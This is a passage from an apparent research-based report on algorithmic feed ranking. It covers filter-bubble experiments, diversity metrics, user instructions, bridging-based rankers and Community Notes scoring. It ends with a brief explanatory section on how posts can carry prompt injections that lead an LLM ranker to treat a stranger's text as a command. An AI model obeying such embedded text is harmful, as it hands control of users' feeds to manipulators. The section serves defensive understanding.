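The activist Eli Pariser popularized the term "filter bubble" in his 2011 book of that name. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) summarises his thesis as the claim that algorithmic personalization narrows what people see, and judges that it "has held up well empirically". It cites findings that recommendations based on similar users' tastes reduce variety over time, and that ranking and users' own choices both make Facebook feeds more politically uniform. That verdict is generous, because studies of Google's search engine and YouTube have found little evidence of filter bubbles. The further claim that narrow feeds drive people apart politically has held up less well in experiments.

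Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, measured what all active adult Facebook users in the United States saw in the summer of 2020. They counted a friend, page or group as like-minded if it shared the user's political leaning. The median user got 50.4% of their posts from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources that leaned the other way. About one user in five got more than three quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. Only 6.9% of what the median user saw was about politics.

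For three months around that year's presidential election, the researchers then moved like-minded sources down the feeds of a random half of 23,377 volunteers. These sources supplied 36.2% of the posts in the changed feeds and 53.7% in the others. Sources that leaned neither way filled more of the freed space than sources from the other side did. The researchers looked for effects on eight measures, including affective polarization, the extremity of people's views and belief in false claims, and found none. The experiment was large enough to rule out any change bigger than 0.12 standard deviations. But people reacted more often to the like-minded posts they still saw.

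This result doesn't show that choosing a one-sided feed is harmless, because the experiment made feeds less one-sided and an instruction may do the opposite. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues avoided making feeds more one-sided, and they warn that adding like-minded posts could have a larger effect than removing them. Three months was also too short to undo any effects of years of using Facebook.

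An experiment on X gives some reason to take that warning seriously. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative in their policy priorities and in their views on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. The overall shift was 0.12 standard deviations. People who switched the other way did not shift back. Neither switch changed affective polarization.

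The likely explanation is that users of the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists and kept following them. Even in chronological order, the share of posts from conservative accounts would then have been nine percentage points higher in their feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Gauthier and colleagues caution that people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the survey missed. Still, an instruction could have the same effect. Someone who asks for more of a subject for three days may follow a dozen new accounts, which stay in the feed after the request expires.

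A post's tone may matter more than which side it comes from. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 American election campaign. The researchers moved hostile partisan posts up in some people's feeds and down in others', which, according to the title, altered affective polarization. The Facebook experiment hardly tested tone, since it only lowered the share of uncivil posts from 3.15% to 2.81%. The two experiments differ in platform, year and method, so the comparison is only suggestive.

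### Variety and extremity are different things

To check a feed for narrowing, a builder needs to measure it. Suppose every political post has a position from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). Extremity is the average distance from zero, ignoring the sign:

extremity = (|s₁| + |s₂| + … + |sₙ|) ÷ n

Each s is one post's position. Variety depends on how evenly the posts are spread over the five positions. A common measure is entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

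variety = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₅ ln p₅) ÷ ln 5

Each p is the share of posts at one position, and empty positions add nothing. The result is 0 if every post has the same position and 1 if all five positions are equally common. The table shows both measures for invented feeds of five posts, along with the variance, which is the average squared distance from the feed's mean.

| Feed | Positions | Extremity | Variety | Variance |
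|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly one side | −2, −2, −2, 0, 2 | 1.6 | 0.59 | 2.56 |
| All neutral | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All one side | −2, −2, −2, −2, −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| One of each | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 1.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Two mild positions | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Two opposite camps | −2, −2, −2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0.42 | 3.84 |

If a user's feed changes from "mostly one side" to "all neutral", its extremity falls from 1.6 to 0. A platform that tracked only extremity would count this as an improvement, although the feed has lost all its variety and the user no longer sees either side's case. Tracking only variety is not enough either, because "all neutral" and "all one side" get the same score.

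Entropy also ignores how far apart the positions are. The feed with two mild positions and the feed with two opposite camps both score 0.42, but the variance of the second is sixteen times as high. In *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026) also measure variance and extremity separately. They apply these measures to the opinions of users simulated by language models, but the same calculations work for posts.

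None of these scores measures how many political posts are left. At Facebook's median share of 6.9%, someone who sees 250 posts a day gets about 17 political ones. If an instruction removes 15 of them, the remaining two can score at most 0.43 for variety, however different they are. The number of posts therefore has to appear beside the score, and the measurement has to cover weeks instead of a day.

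### What people did with sliders

In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) report the closest test of whether user control narrows a feed. They ran it between September and December 2021, and participants used sliders rather than written instructions.

The 102 participants, all American voters, first gave their opinions on 11 political topics, such as guns, taxes and abortion, and said how much each one interested them. The system then recommended news articles rated from −2 to +2, one at a time, and each participant voted up or down on 30 of them, which took about an hour. Half the participants could only vote. The other half also had sliders for each topic, which showed the average political position of the articles the system ranked highest and how many dealt with that topic. Moving a slider changed the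 ranking immediately. The system opened the slider page after every five articles, so nobody could overlook it.

The system based 60% of an article's score on how well it matched the person's stated opinions and interests, and 40% on a prediction from their votes. It used this formula for both groups, but only the slider group could revise their stated opinions and interests. Liu and colleagues then compared the 200 highest-ranked articles at the start and end of each session.

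| Change during the session | Sliders and voting | Voting only |
|---|---|---|
| Extremity, all participants | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| Extremity, third with the most extreme start | −0.40 | about −0.01 |
| Extremity, middle third | −0.43 | about −0.12 |
| Extremity, third with the mildest start | +0.15 | −0.12 |
| Variety, all participants | −0.17 | −0.16 |

People who began with extreme articles tended to use the sliders to move towards the centre. Some of those who began with mild ones moved outwards, but the evidence is weak, because their average rise of 0.15 could easily be chance (p = 0.196). The rise is significant only when compared with the change in the voting group (p = 0.034), whose recommendations became milder.

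Liu and colleagues used four measures, so they also marked which results met a stricter significance threshold of 0.0125. The loss of political variety met it in both groups, with and without sliders, which makes it the firmest finding. None of the differences in extremity between the two groups met it.

To check an instruction's effect, it is better to compare the feed with the one the same person would have received at the same time without the instruction. A platform can compute that second feed without showing it to anyone. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the sliders would have seemed responsible for the whole drop of 0.17, although voting alone produced a drop of 0.16.

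Asking users what they see is a poor substitute for measuring it. Both groups in Liu and colleagues' study agreed that they had seen a diverse range of political views, but agreement dropped substantially in the voting group after its members saw a chart of the positions of the articles they had received. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), an experiment in which people used X's algorithmic and chronological feeds for a week each, similarly found that their opinions of the platform and its news stayed largely stable despite big changes in content. They did respond to differences in the political bias of the news.

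### The missing test of written instructions

No published experiment seems to measure whether writing an instruction makes a feed politically narrower. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) come closest in *Compass*. They built a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that lets users type in subjects they want to see more of or avoid. The extension removes unwanted videos. If fewer than 6% of recent videos match a subject the user wants more of, it searches for matching videos and plays them in a background tab to signal the interest to YouTube's own ranker.

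Fifteen people took part for ten days. Eight used the full version, which also asked questions in the feed and kept adjusting it, while the other seven had to open a settings page and start each adjustment themselves. Videos that matched a request for more made up 49.3% of the first group's feeds and 20.3% of the second group's, but the two groups' feeds did not differ significantly in variety of content. This is mildly reassuring at best, because both groups wrote preferences and the study can't show what their feeds would have looked like without them. A sample of fifteen is also too small to detect a moderate loss of variety, and Barua and colleagues did not measure political variety.

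One participant's experience shows that an instruction can also widen a feed. Their recommendations were mostly classic rock and guitar videos, and they doubted that electronic music production would ever turn up by itself, but it appeared once they asked for it. However, participants mostly named particular subjects and seldom asked for variety in general.

Research on search suggests that plain-language instructions might narrow what people see. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites earlier work in which people who searched by conversing with a language model saw a more selective range of information, even when the designers had made the model neutral. Searching this way differs from scrolling a feed, but a feed that takes instructions also lets people phrase a request in a way that favours what they already believe.

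Written instructions could be better or worse than sliders. Users can ask for "the best arguments on both sides", which no slider in Liu and colleagues' study let them do. But they can also remove a whole subject with two words, without being shown how their feed is currently set.

### Whether a chosen bubble is a harm

On the day a user writes "no politics", they know they are narrowing their feed and have chosen to do so. The usual complaint about filter bubbles, as Liu and colleagues describe it, is that people often don't know they are in one and have little direct control over it, so it doesn't apply that day. People have always chosen their newspapers and walked away from arguments, and they have no obligation to read the news when they want to spend ten minutes looking at dogs.

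A platform that overrode the request for the user's own good would return them to its ordinary feed, which is ranked for engagement, and would also have to show that this feed is better for them. This would have been difficult on X in 2023, where engagement ranking also narrowed the news people saw. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in people's chronological feeds but only 11.3% in their algorithmic ones, while political activists wrote 21.5% of the chronological posts and 27.3% of the algorithmic ones.

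For some people, a narrower feed is a relief. *SteerEval* uses a person avoiding content that triggers distress as its motivating example. The Facebook user with health anxiety who asked more than 100 times for less medical content had a similar need. Someone who receives racist abuse has no duty to keep reading it. Even a request to hide a viewpoint can be reasonable, as when a gay user doesn't want to see another argument against same-sex marriage.

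The most serious objection is that an instruction could leave people without shared facts. Neighbours can argue usefully about closing a street only if they all know that the council is closing it. The risk depends on where else people get their news. Nyhan and colleagues point out that social media supplies a small part of most people's information, alongside television and friends. But Gauthier and colleagues cite a survey in which a quarter of American adults named social media as their main source of news. If one of these adults writes a broad exclusion, the news it hides may never reach them. Nobody knows how many people are in that position.

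People can also forget their old instructions. In the *Compass* study, one of the seven people who had only the settings page forgot that the system existed, and called it "out of sight, out of mind". Between them, the seven refined a preference once in ten days. Someone who writes "no election news" on the morning after a defeat may still be missing notices about polling stations four years later. By then the feed reflects a choice they no longer remember making, so the original complaint about filter bubbles applies again.

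A person's exclusions can also affect other people. The opponent who saw the ambulance get stuck needs to reach the plan's supporters far more than fellow opponents. And because rankers learn from engagement, if everyone who dislikes quarrels stops receiving political posts, most of the remaining evidence about which political posts are popular will come from people who enjoy quarrels. This second effect is untested. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a modelling study, users of a chronological feed engaged less overall but spread their attention more evenly over the accounts they already followed. So a feed's design can affect who gets heard even if removing the algorithm does not change individual opinions, as in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment.

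These objections don't justify refusing requests for less of a topic or a tone. They mainly concern instructions that hide more than the user intended or last longer than the user wanted, and better design can deal with both. A request for less of a viewpoint is harder to defend because the feed looks complete even though that viewpoint is missing. A platform could reasonably honour it but check with the user more often, and suggest filtering by tone instead when the user seems to mind the hostility more than the viewpoint.

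### Remedies that leave the choice with the user

An expiry date keeps old instructions from piling up, but when it arrives, the platform should ask the user whether to keep, change or drop the instruction. A request to avoid spoilers can lapse without notice after the final episode, but one written after a bereavement should not. If an instruction protects the user from distress, it should stay in force until they answer. Given what happened on X, the message could also list the accounts the user started following because of the instruction.

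In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 19 people a mock-up of TikTok with a setting for whether recommendations should rely on recent or long-term activity. It also had a diary that linked the user's actions over the past few months to changes in the feed. The mock-up was meant to provoke discussion, so it can't show whether people would keep using such controls. Combined with the log of instructions that Cheng and colleagues suggest, such a diary would help users trace a topic's absence from their feed to an instruction they wrote months earlier.

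Reminders have better evidence behind them. The full version of Compass periodically showed users each preference's effect, such as how many matching videos it had brought in over the past 48 hours. These users refined their preferences an average of 11.5 times each, and made 73 of their 92 refinements without leaving the feed. They rated the full version as easy to use as the other group rated the plain one. The full version also had other new features, so these results can't be credited to the reminders alone. Frequent interruptions may also make recommendations less enjoyable, since people in Liu and colleagues' slider group, whom the system kept sending to the slider page, reported enjoying the recommendations less than the voting group did.

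The most useful remedy may be to show users what an instruction has removed. Cheng and colleagues also propose a word cloud that puts the topics a user has seen inside a bubble and topics that were prominent for other people outside it. This would show that a topic is missing, but not which instruction removed it or whether anything important was removed with it. A plain count could show both, for example by telling the user that "no politics" hid 40 posts this week, two of them official notices about their area. The user could then change the instruction to "no politics, except notices about my street".

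If the system applies an exclusion while it gathers posts, it may never record what it left out. To show people their hidden posts, it would have to keep at least a sample of them. A list of these posts could expose people to exactly what they asked to avoid, so it should start with counts and bland descriptions and show the posts themselves only after another tap.

Builders can also widen a feed by adding posts the user didn't ask for, as Bonsai did with a hidden line about neutral content. Rankings designed to reduce polarization, such as those in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), raise the same issue of consent if a platform applies them on top of a user's instruction. The platform could label the added posts, say what share of the feed they take up and let the user switch them off.

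## Adding content that appeals across political divides

A ranker that follows instructions serves one person at a time. Some researchers also want rankers to help people on opposite sides of a dispute understand and trust each other. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) call this bridging in *Bridging Systems*. They stress that it doesn't mean ending disagreement or moving everyone towards the centre. It also involves more than showing people the other side's posts, which in some settings increases hostility.

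Software can't observe understanding or trust, so it has to measure something else instead. Ovadya and Thorburn consider approval from people who normally disagree a particularly promising signal. Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on different sides of a divide value, even if other posts get more likes in total.

### Popularity and shared approval

In an invented example, 100 supporters and 100 opponents of the plan to close residential streets to through traffic each see four posts about it. A popularity ranking adds up all the likes each post receives, while a simple bridging score takes the lower of the two sides' like counts.

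| Post | Likes from 100 supporters | Likes from 100 opponents | Popularity | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supporter mocks the plan's opponents | 90 | 4 | 94 (1st) | 4 (3rd) |
| A resident compares traffic counts from before and after a trial | 45 | 40 | 85 (2nd) | 40 (1st) |
| An opponent accuses the council of corruption | 3 | 80 | 83 (3rd) | 3 (4th) |
| The council announces the closing date | 30 | 32 | 62 (4th) | 30 (2nd) |

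The mockery gets the most likes but ranks third, because almost nobody outside one camp likes it. The traffic counts rank first, although fewer than half of each camp like them. Even if the town had four supporters for every opponent, a post that pleased every supporter and no opponents would please 80% of residents and still have a bridging score of zero.

People can approve of a post without agreeing with it. An opponent of the plan may appreciate honest traffic counts even if the counts favour the plan. But both sides may also approve of posts unrelated to the dispute. A photo of a dog asleep in the closed road might get 70 likes from each side and outrank every post in the table, without helping anyone understand their neighbours. Ovadya and Thorburn give puppy videos as an example of this. A builder can partly avoid the problem by comparing political posts only with each other.

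In the table, each person's side and how each side will react are also taken as given, but real systems have to infer both.

### Finding agreement in people's ratings

Community Notes, a feature of X, lets volunteers add context to misleading posts in short notes. X shows a note publicly if enough contributors with different points of view rate it as helpful. It has also published the algorithm and the ratings. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) explains how the software detected those points of view at the time. The feature was then still called Birdwatch, and Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues worked at Twitter.

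The method is matrix factorization. Picture a huge table with a row for each rater and a column for each note. A cell contains 1 if the rater found the note helpful and 0 if not, and most cells are blank. The software looks for a few numbers for each rater and each note that reproduce the filled cells as closely as possible:

predicted rating = μ + rater's intercept + note's intercept + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

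Here μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful. The rater's intercept accounts for unusually generous or strict raters. The two viewpoints are positive or negative numbers, so their product raises the prediction when rater and note lean the same way and lowers it when they lean opposite ways. The note's intercept is the helpfulness that the other terms can't explain, and it is the note's score.

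The software has no information about anyone's politics. It starts with people's ratings of notes and adjusts all the numbers until its predictions fit those ratings. People who tend to rate the same notes alike end up with similar viewpoint numbers, whatever the reason for their agreement.

Two hypothetical notes show why the intercept matters. Each has 20 ratings, 18 of them "helpful". For simplicity, the example assumes that μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, and every rater's viewpoint is either +1 or −1.

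| | Helpful ratings from the +1 side | Helpful ratings from the −1 side | Share helpful | Note's viewpoint | Note's intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 18 of 18 | 0 of 2 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Shared note | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0 | 0.7 |

For the partisan note, the formula has to predict 1 for one side and 0 for the other, which it does with 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. For the shared note, the correct prediction for both sides is 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9. Both notes would have passed Twitter's earlier method, which required 84% of votes to be helpful. The 2022 version required an intercept of at least 0.40, so the shared note, with an intercept of 0.7, would have appeared, but the partisan note, with 0.3, would not. Notes with an intercept of −0.08 or below counted as unhelpful, and those in between needed more ratings.

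The real calculation also penalises large numbers, to keep a few ratings from having too much influence. The penalty on intercepts was five times the penalty on viewpoints. The software therefore attributed ratings to viewpoint wherever it could, and a note got a high intercept only if raters with varied viewpoints liked it.

Twitter tested the method by showing people misleading tweets with or without a note. In a December 2021 survey, people who saw a note chosen by matrix factorization were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the earlier vote. Wojcik and colleagues used this survey to choose between methods, which tends to overstate the chosen method's effect, so the 26% found in a new survey in April 2022 is probably the better estimate. Republicans found the new method's notes more helpful than the old ones by about ten percentage points, and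 Democrats by about three.

Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar rule for Meta's apps, where people who disagreed about earlier notes have to agree that a new one is helpful. Organised groups can try to sway such ratings, as Telegram channels have done on X, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes*.

The method is harder to use for a feed. In Twitter's pilot, the median note had four ratings, one fewer than the minimum for a score. Many posts in a feed are only minutes old, and their first likes probably come from the author's followers, who tend to share the author's politics.

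### Predicting what each side would like

A language model can estimate both sides' approval before anyone has reacted to a post. A team that included Thorburn and Milli built such a ranker, called Diverse Approval, for *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, an experiment in the United States. It worked as follows:

1. Every six hours, software collected recent posts from a fixed list of sources, mostly news outlets with little political slant, civil society organisations, state governors and members of Congress.
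2. A small language model picked out the civic posts, meaning those about political or social issues.
3. GPT-4o mini rated from 1 to 5 how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican would find each post, and did the same for an average Democrat.
4. The software kept posts that scored at least 3 with both. It favoured those with the highest bridging score, which was the lower of the two ratings.
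5. When someone opened their feed, the ranker replaced the civic posts in it with posts from this stock. If civic posts made up less than 15% of the feed, it added more.

A post rated 5 by the imagined Democrat and 2 by the imagined Republican would be left out, while one rated 3 by both could go in. The added posts came from the same pool for everyone, so the ranker did not consider individual interests.

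The third step, rating approval, is the weak point. The researchers found that the model that recognised civic posts was 89% accurate, but they did not systematically check the approval ratings. Nobody knows how closely GPT-4o mini's estimates of the average Republican's approval match the views of real Republicans, who differ among themselves about trade, religion and much else.

### Five rankers during an election

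The experiment compared Diverse Approval with four other rankers between September 2024 and February 2025, a period that included the US presidential election. The participants were 9,386 people who installed a Chrome extension on their computers. When they opened Facebook, Reddit or X, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which had half a second to change them. A control group's posts also went to the server but came back unchanged, so slower loading could not explain any difference between the groups.

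Two of the rankers only reordered posts and comments. Uprank Bridging used classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, to rate each one for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity, and put those with the highest average first. This definition of bridging depends on how people write rather than on who approves. The second, Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, also subtracted points for hostile or manipulative writing:

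score = constructive qualities − ½ × manipulative rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

Each term is an average of several ratings from 0 to 1. Manipulative rhetoric includes fearmongering and stereotyping, while toxicity includes insults and threats. Moral outrage alone lowers a post's score only slightly, by about 0.06 points at the highest possible rating, compared with 0.17 for fearmongering. The furious report of an ambulance stuck at a barrier tells a personal story, so it could still rank well if its author didn't insult anyone.

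The other two rankers added new posts. Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of a feed with posts that went against expectations, such as a prominent conservative expressing support for a Democratic politician. Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, chosen to match the person's interests. A quarter of the selection came from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones.

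The table shows results relative to the control group. Polarization and reported experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes per day. An asterisk marks results that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the ranker had no effect.

| Ranker | Affective polarization | Reported experience | Facebook | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
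| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| All rankers together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | −0.20* | +0.32* |

To measure affective polarization, the researchers asked people how warmly they felt towards each party's voters, on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees, and how comfortable they were having friends from each party. The combined measure fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap in warmth between people's own side and the other side averaged about 40 degrees, and it shrank by 1.5 degrees. The researchers note that this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the change would undo two and a half years of growth.

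That comparison makes a small effect sound large. The fall of 1.5 degrees is also not statistically significant at the usual 5% level on its own, although the combined measure is. The researchers had planned to examine ten main outcomes. If none of them had really changed, and they were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one would look significant. The estimates for all five rankers are in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring, but they share one control group, so they aren't independent.

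The researchers found no measurable overall effect on most other outcomes: well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side, support for partisan violence, and beliefs about the other side's support for it. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Users reported a slightly worse experience on a measure of whether they had learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. The clear declines came with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both put posts users hadn't chosen into their feeds.

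The time figures in the bottom row are supposed to cover all five rankers, but they match the paper's separate figures for the two reordering rankers almost exactly. A plain average of the five results would be about −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. The discrepancy probably arose because the analysis compared each day's use with that of a control group whose starting date matched only the two reordering rankers. So the rise of 0.32 minutes on X, about a tenth of the time participants spent there, is best read as a result for reordering by tone. Diverse Approval, which comes closest to ranking by shared approval, cut time on X by half a minute.

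The sample limits how far the results apply. About 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned that way, and 43% had a college degree. The researchers approached more than 250,000 people to recruit participants, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout was similar across the groups, which keeps the comparison fair, but people willing to keep a research extension for months may not react like everyone else. The extension changed feeds only on computers, where participants spent around nine minutes a day on the three sites, so the same rankers might have had a larger effect on phones.

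### More common ground or less hostility

Piccardi and colleagues took a narrower approach in the experiment mentioned earlier, published in *Science* in 2025. They moved hostile partisan posts up or down people's X feeds rather than looking for posts that both sides would like. Moving the hostile posts down reduced polarization by 2.1 degrees, according to the figures in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*.

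The effect Piccardi and colleagues found is larger than the 1.5 degrees from the five rankers, but the two aren't directly comparable. Piccardi and colleagues measured a change after ten days on one platform, while the longer study averaged over several kinds of ranker and three platforms, months after the changes began. An effect that lasts for months matters more than one of the same size that fades after a week. The longer study cites a review in which attempts to reduce polarization had an average effect of 5.4 degrees, but most of those were single sessions that no platform could repeat for millions of people.

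The two experiments suggest that hiding hostility may matter more than promoting agreement. Promoting constructive posts had no clear effect by itself, but promoting them while demoting toxic posts did. Diverse Approval, which chose posts that GPT-4o mini predicted both parties would like, had the smallest estimated effect. However, the differences between the rankers could be due to chance, and Diverse Approval may have failed because those predictions were wrong.

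Add News reduced polarization without removing anything, so it does not fit this pattern. It also didn't improve people's knowledge of the news, so how it worked is unclear. In an earlier experiment by Levy, which the researchers cite, people subscribed to news outlets from the other side when asked to, and polarization fell by about one degree. This suggests that at least some people will accept unfamiliar sources when offered them, and offering sources is easier to reconcile with user control than inserting posts unasked.

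### When the user has already given an instruction

None of the five rankers had to follow written instructions. A platform that combines such a ranker with written instructions has to decide what happens when a person asks for bridging content, doesn't mention it, or rules it out.

Users who ask for bridging content may want different things. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) describes hypothetical users who ask to keep politics but see less outrage, or to see thoughtful arguments from people outside their usual circle. The first request concerns tone, and a ranker could meet it with scores like Jigsaw's. To meet the second, the ranker must also know who is outside the user's circle. A system that treats both as requests for "constructive posts" could fill the second user's feed with polite posts from people who already agree with them.

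MySky, a feed on Bluesky, uses bridging by default. Jonathan Stray, who also led the experiment with the five rankers, explains each stage of the feed in *MySky*, an AT Protocol article from September 2026. The feed collects posts from people the user follows, posts those people liked, posts by authors or on subjects the user has shown interest in, and popular posts from across the network. It scores each post for predicted engagement and constructiveness, weighting the two equally unless the user changes the balance. Finally, it keeps any one author or subject from dominating the feed.

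A settings panel shows these stages and lets the user change them. Another panel, "Why Am I Seeing This?", shows where a post came from and how each score affected its place in the feed. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, more than 60,000 people were using MySky by the end of August. At that point users controlled it through settings. Stray wrote in the September article that a tool to let people describe what they want in their own words was "coming soon".

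As with the control weight, a small change in this balance can move an angry quarrel back above a careful argument in the feed. Showing users the pipeline helps them notice when that happens.

MySky's score resembles the one used by Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, a ranker that reduced polarization in the experiment. That ranker ordered posts by its score alone, whereas MySky gives its score only half the weight. There seems to be no experiment on MySky itself, and its users chose to subscribe, so they may have been less hostile to begin with.

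Conflicts are sharper when a user rules something out. If a user has written "no politics", three of the five rankers would break that instruction. Diverse Approval would fill at least 15% of the feed with civic posts, and Add News would insert public affairs content. Challenging Stereotypes replaces the most political fifth of the posts it receives, so in a feed without politics it would replace posts about subjects such as dogs and football with posts about party politics. The other two rankers would not break the instruction, because they only reorder the posts that remain.

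Even reordering can override an instruction if a platform adds a bridging score to the sum. For example, a user might ask to see nothing against the street plan, and an opponent's calm argument might have an instruction score of −1 and a bridging score of 0.8. If the control weight is 0.5 and the bridging weight is 1, the post loses 0.5 and gains 0.8, so it rises in the user's feed. A platform can prevent this by applying exclusions before it calculates the bridging score, so that bridging only reorders posts the instruction allows.

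### The case for a default that users can remove

Very few people change their feed settings, so a constructive feed that users have to look for will mostly reach those who are already curious about the other side. Making it the default would reach other users too. A default can also affect people who never see the setting, because writers adapt to what gets attention. In an essay for the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, Aviv Ovadya argued that bridging could change the incentives of politicians, many of whom now have to write for engagement ranking, and make careful journalism more profitable. These benefits require a large audience, and the experiment with five rankers could not test them because it changed which posts participants saw without giving the people who wrote the posts a reason to change.

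Supporters of a default also argue that a platform has no neutral option. Engagement ranking already favours some kinds of political speech, which users didn't ask for either. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* that a language model told only to match a person's interests also has political effects. They gave three language models the viewing histories of 97 Americans and asked the models to reorder the videos YouTube had recommended.

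When the prompt asked only for a good match, the models chose more relevant videos than YouTube had, but from a narrower political range. Two of the three also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up for people who had watched such videos before. The researchers then changed the prompt to also ask for a broader range of topics and views and for conspiracies and extremism to be demoted. All three models then reduced exposure to such material, and their results still matched people's interests better than YouTube's order. Ghasemian and colleagues conclude that a prompt always carries value judgments. Nobody watched the reordered recommendations, so the study can't show whether viewers would have accepted them.

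### The case against aims nobody requested

Every ranker has values, but that doesn't settle who may choose them. A user who writes an instruction has told the platform what they want from their feed, and a platform that ranks with a hidden social aim uses that feed to change their attitudes instead. Users may not want all of the change, either. Participants in the 2024 experiment seemed to grow cooler towards their own side as well as warmer towards the other, although neither shift was significant on its own. Those participants had agreed to take part in research, whereas an ordinary user who asked for Arsenal and dogs has not.

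Some critics reject the aim itself, including Clyde (2022), who replied to Ovadya's proposal in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge related arguments that conflict can drive social change and that a democracy may need it to decide what to do. Tenants who expose a landlord's neglect are unlikely to win landlords' approval, so a ranking by shared approval could bury their campaign even if it is accurate. A ranking by tone would be better for them if they wrote calmly.

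Even people who accept the aim may disagree about what counts as success. Ovadya and Thorburn cite a study in which one intervention made people less hostile towards the other party but more supportive of violence against it. A platform that tracked only affective polarization, meaning hostility towards the other party, would have adopted the intervention.

Someone also has to define the sides. Diverse Approval used GPT-4o mini to simulate an average Republican and an average Democrat, which left out everyone who was neither. The 2022 version of Community Notes placed all raters along the single dimension that best explained their disagreements. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second dimension, but it hardly improved the predictions. MySky's score doesn't use sides, so it can't measure whether a polite post appeals to people across a divide. Its developers hope eventually to identify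 the real points of friction within a community. Tech and Social Cohesion notes that these differ between Philadelphia, Lagos and Karachi.

The risk is greatest for people outside the main divide. Ovadya and Thorburn warn that left and right may share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority, in which case a post expressing it will look like common ground. Suppose 60 of 100 supporters of the street plan and 60 of 100 opponents like a post blaming the traffic on residents of a refugee hostel. Its bridging score is 60, higher than that of any post in the earlier table. If 15 people on each side like a hostel resident's reply, the reply scores 15.

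Counting the hostel's residents as a third side would fix this example, because a post that none of them liked would score zero. But this rule gives a veto to every group the platform recognises. With twenty groups, hardly any political posts would pass, and the feed would fill up with uncontroversial posts such as pictures of sleeping dogs. The platform would also have to decide which minorities count and know who belongs to them.

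The rules for choosing raters can also exclude a minority. In the 2022 version of Community Notes, the software first gave every note a provisional label, then excluded raters whose early ratings had matched those labels less than 66% of the time. This kept out careless and malicious raters, but it would also have kept out someone who regularly saw a fault that both larger groups had missed.

The evidence supports a modest default, such as reordering posts by tone, better than an ambitious one. Reordering by tone reduced polarization in one of its two versions, made no measurable difference to people's reported experience, and doesn't require guessing anyone's party. It can also work within an exclusion such as "no politics". An average benefit of 0.03 standard deviations justifies trying such a default if users can see it and switch it off, but it doesn't justify overriding what a user has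 asked for. Inserting political posts into a feed should require the user's consent.

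## Protecting the ranker from posts written to manipulate it

When a language model ranks posts by how well they match users' written instructions, people have a new way to reach those users, which is to get a high rating from the model. A ticket tout who wants Arsenal fans to see an advert used to need likes and replies. Now the tout also gains if the model rates the advert as a perfect match for "Arsenal news". The tout can get that rating in several ways, some of which don't involve tricking the model.

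### Why a model can take a post for a command

To score a post, a system usually puts its own directions, the user's instruction and the post into one prompt. It may mark where each part begins, but the model still reads them as one stream of text. Because the model is trained to follow directions, it may also follow those in a stranger's post. A prompt injection is text placed in content so that a language model will treat it as a command.

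In *The Ranking Blind Spot*, Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to two kinds of confusion. The model may fail to separate a document's content from the commands it should obey, or it may abandon its original criterion when it meets a conflicting one.

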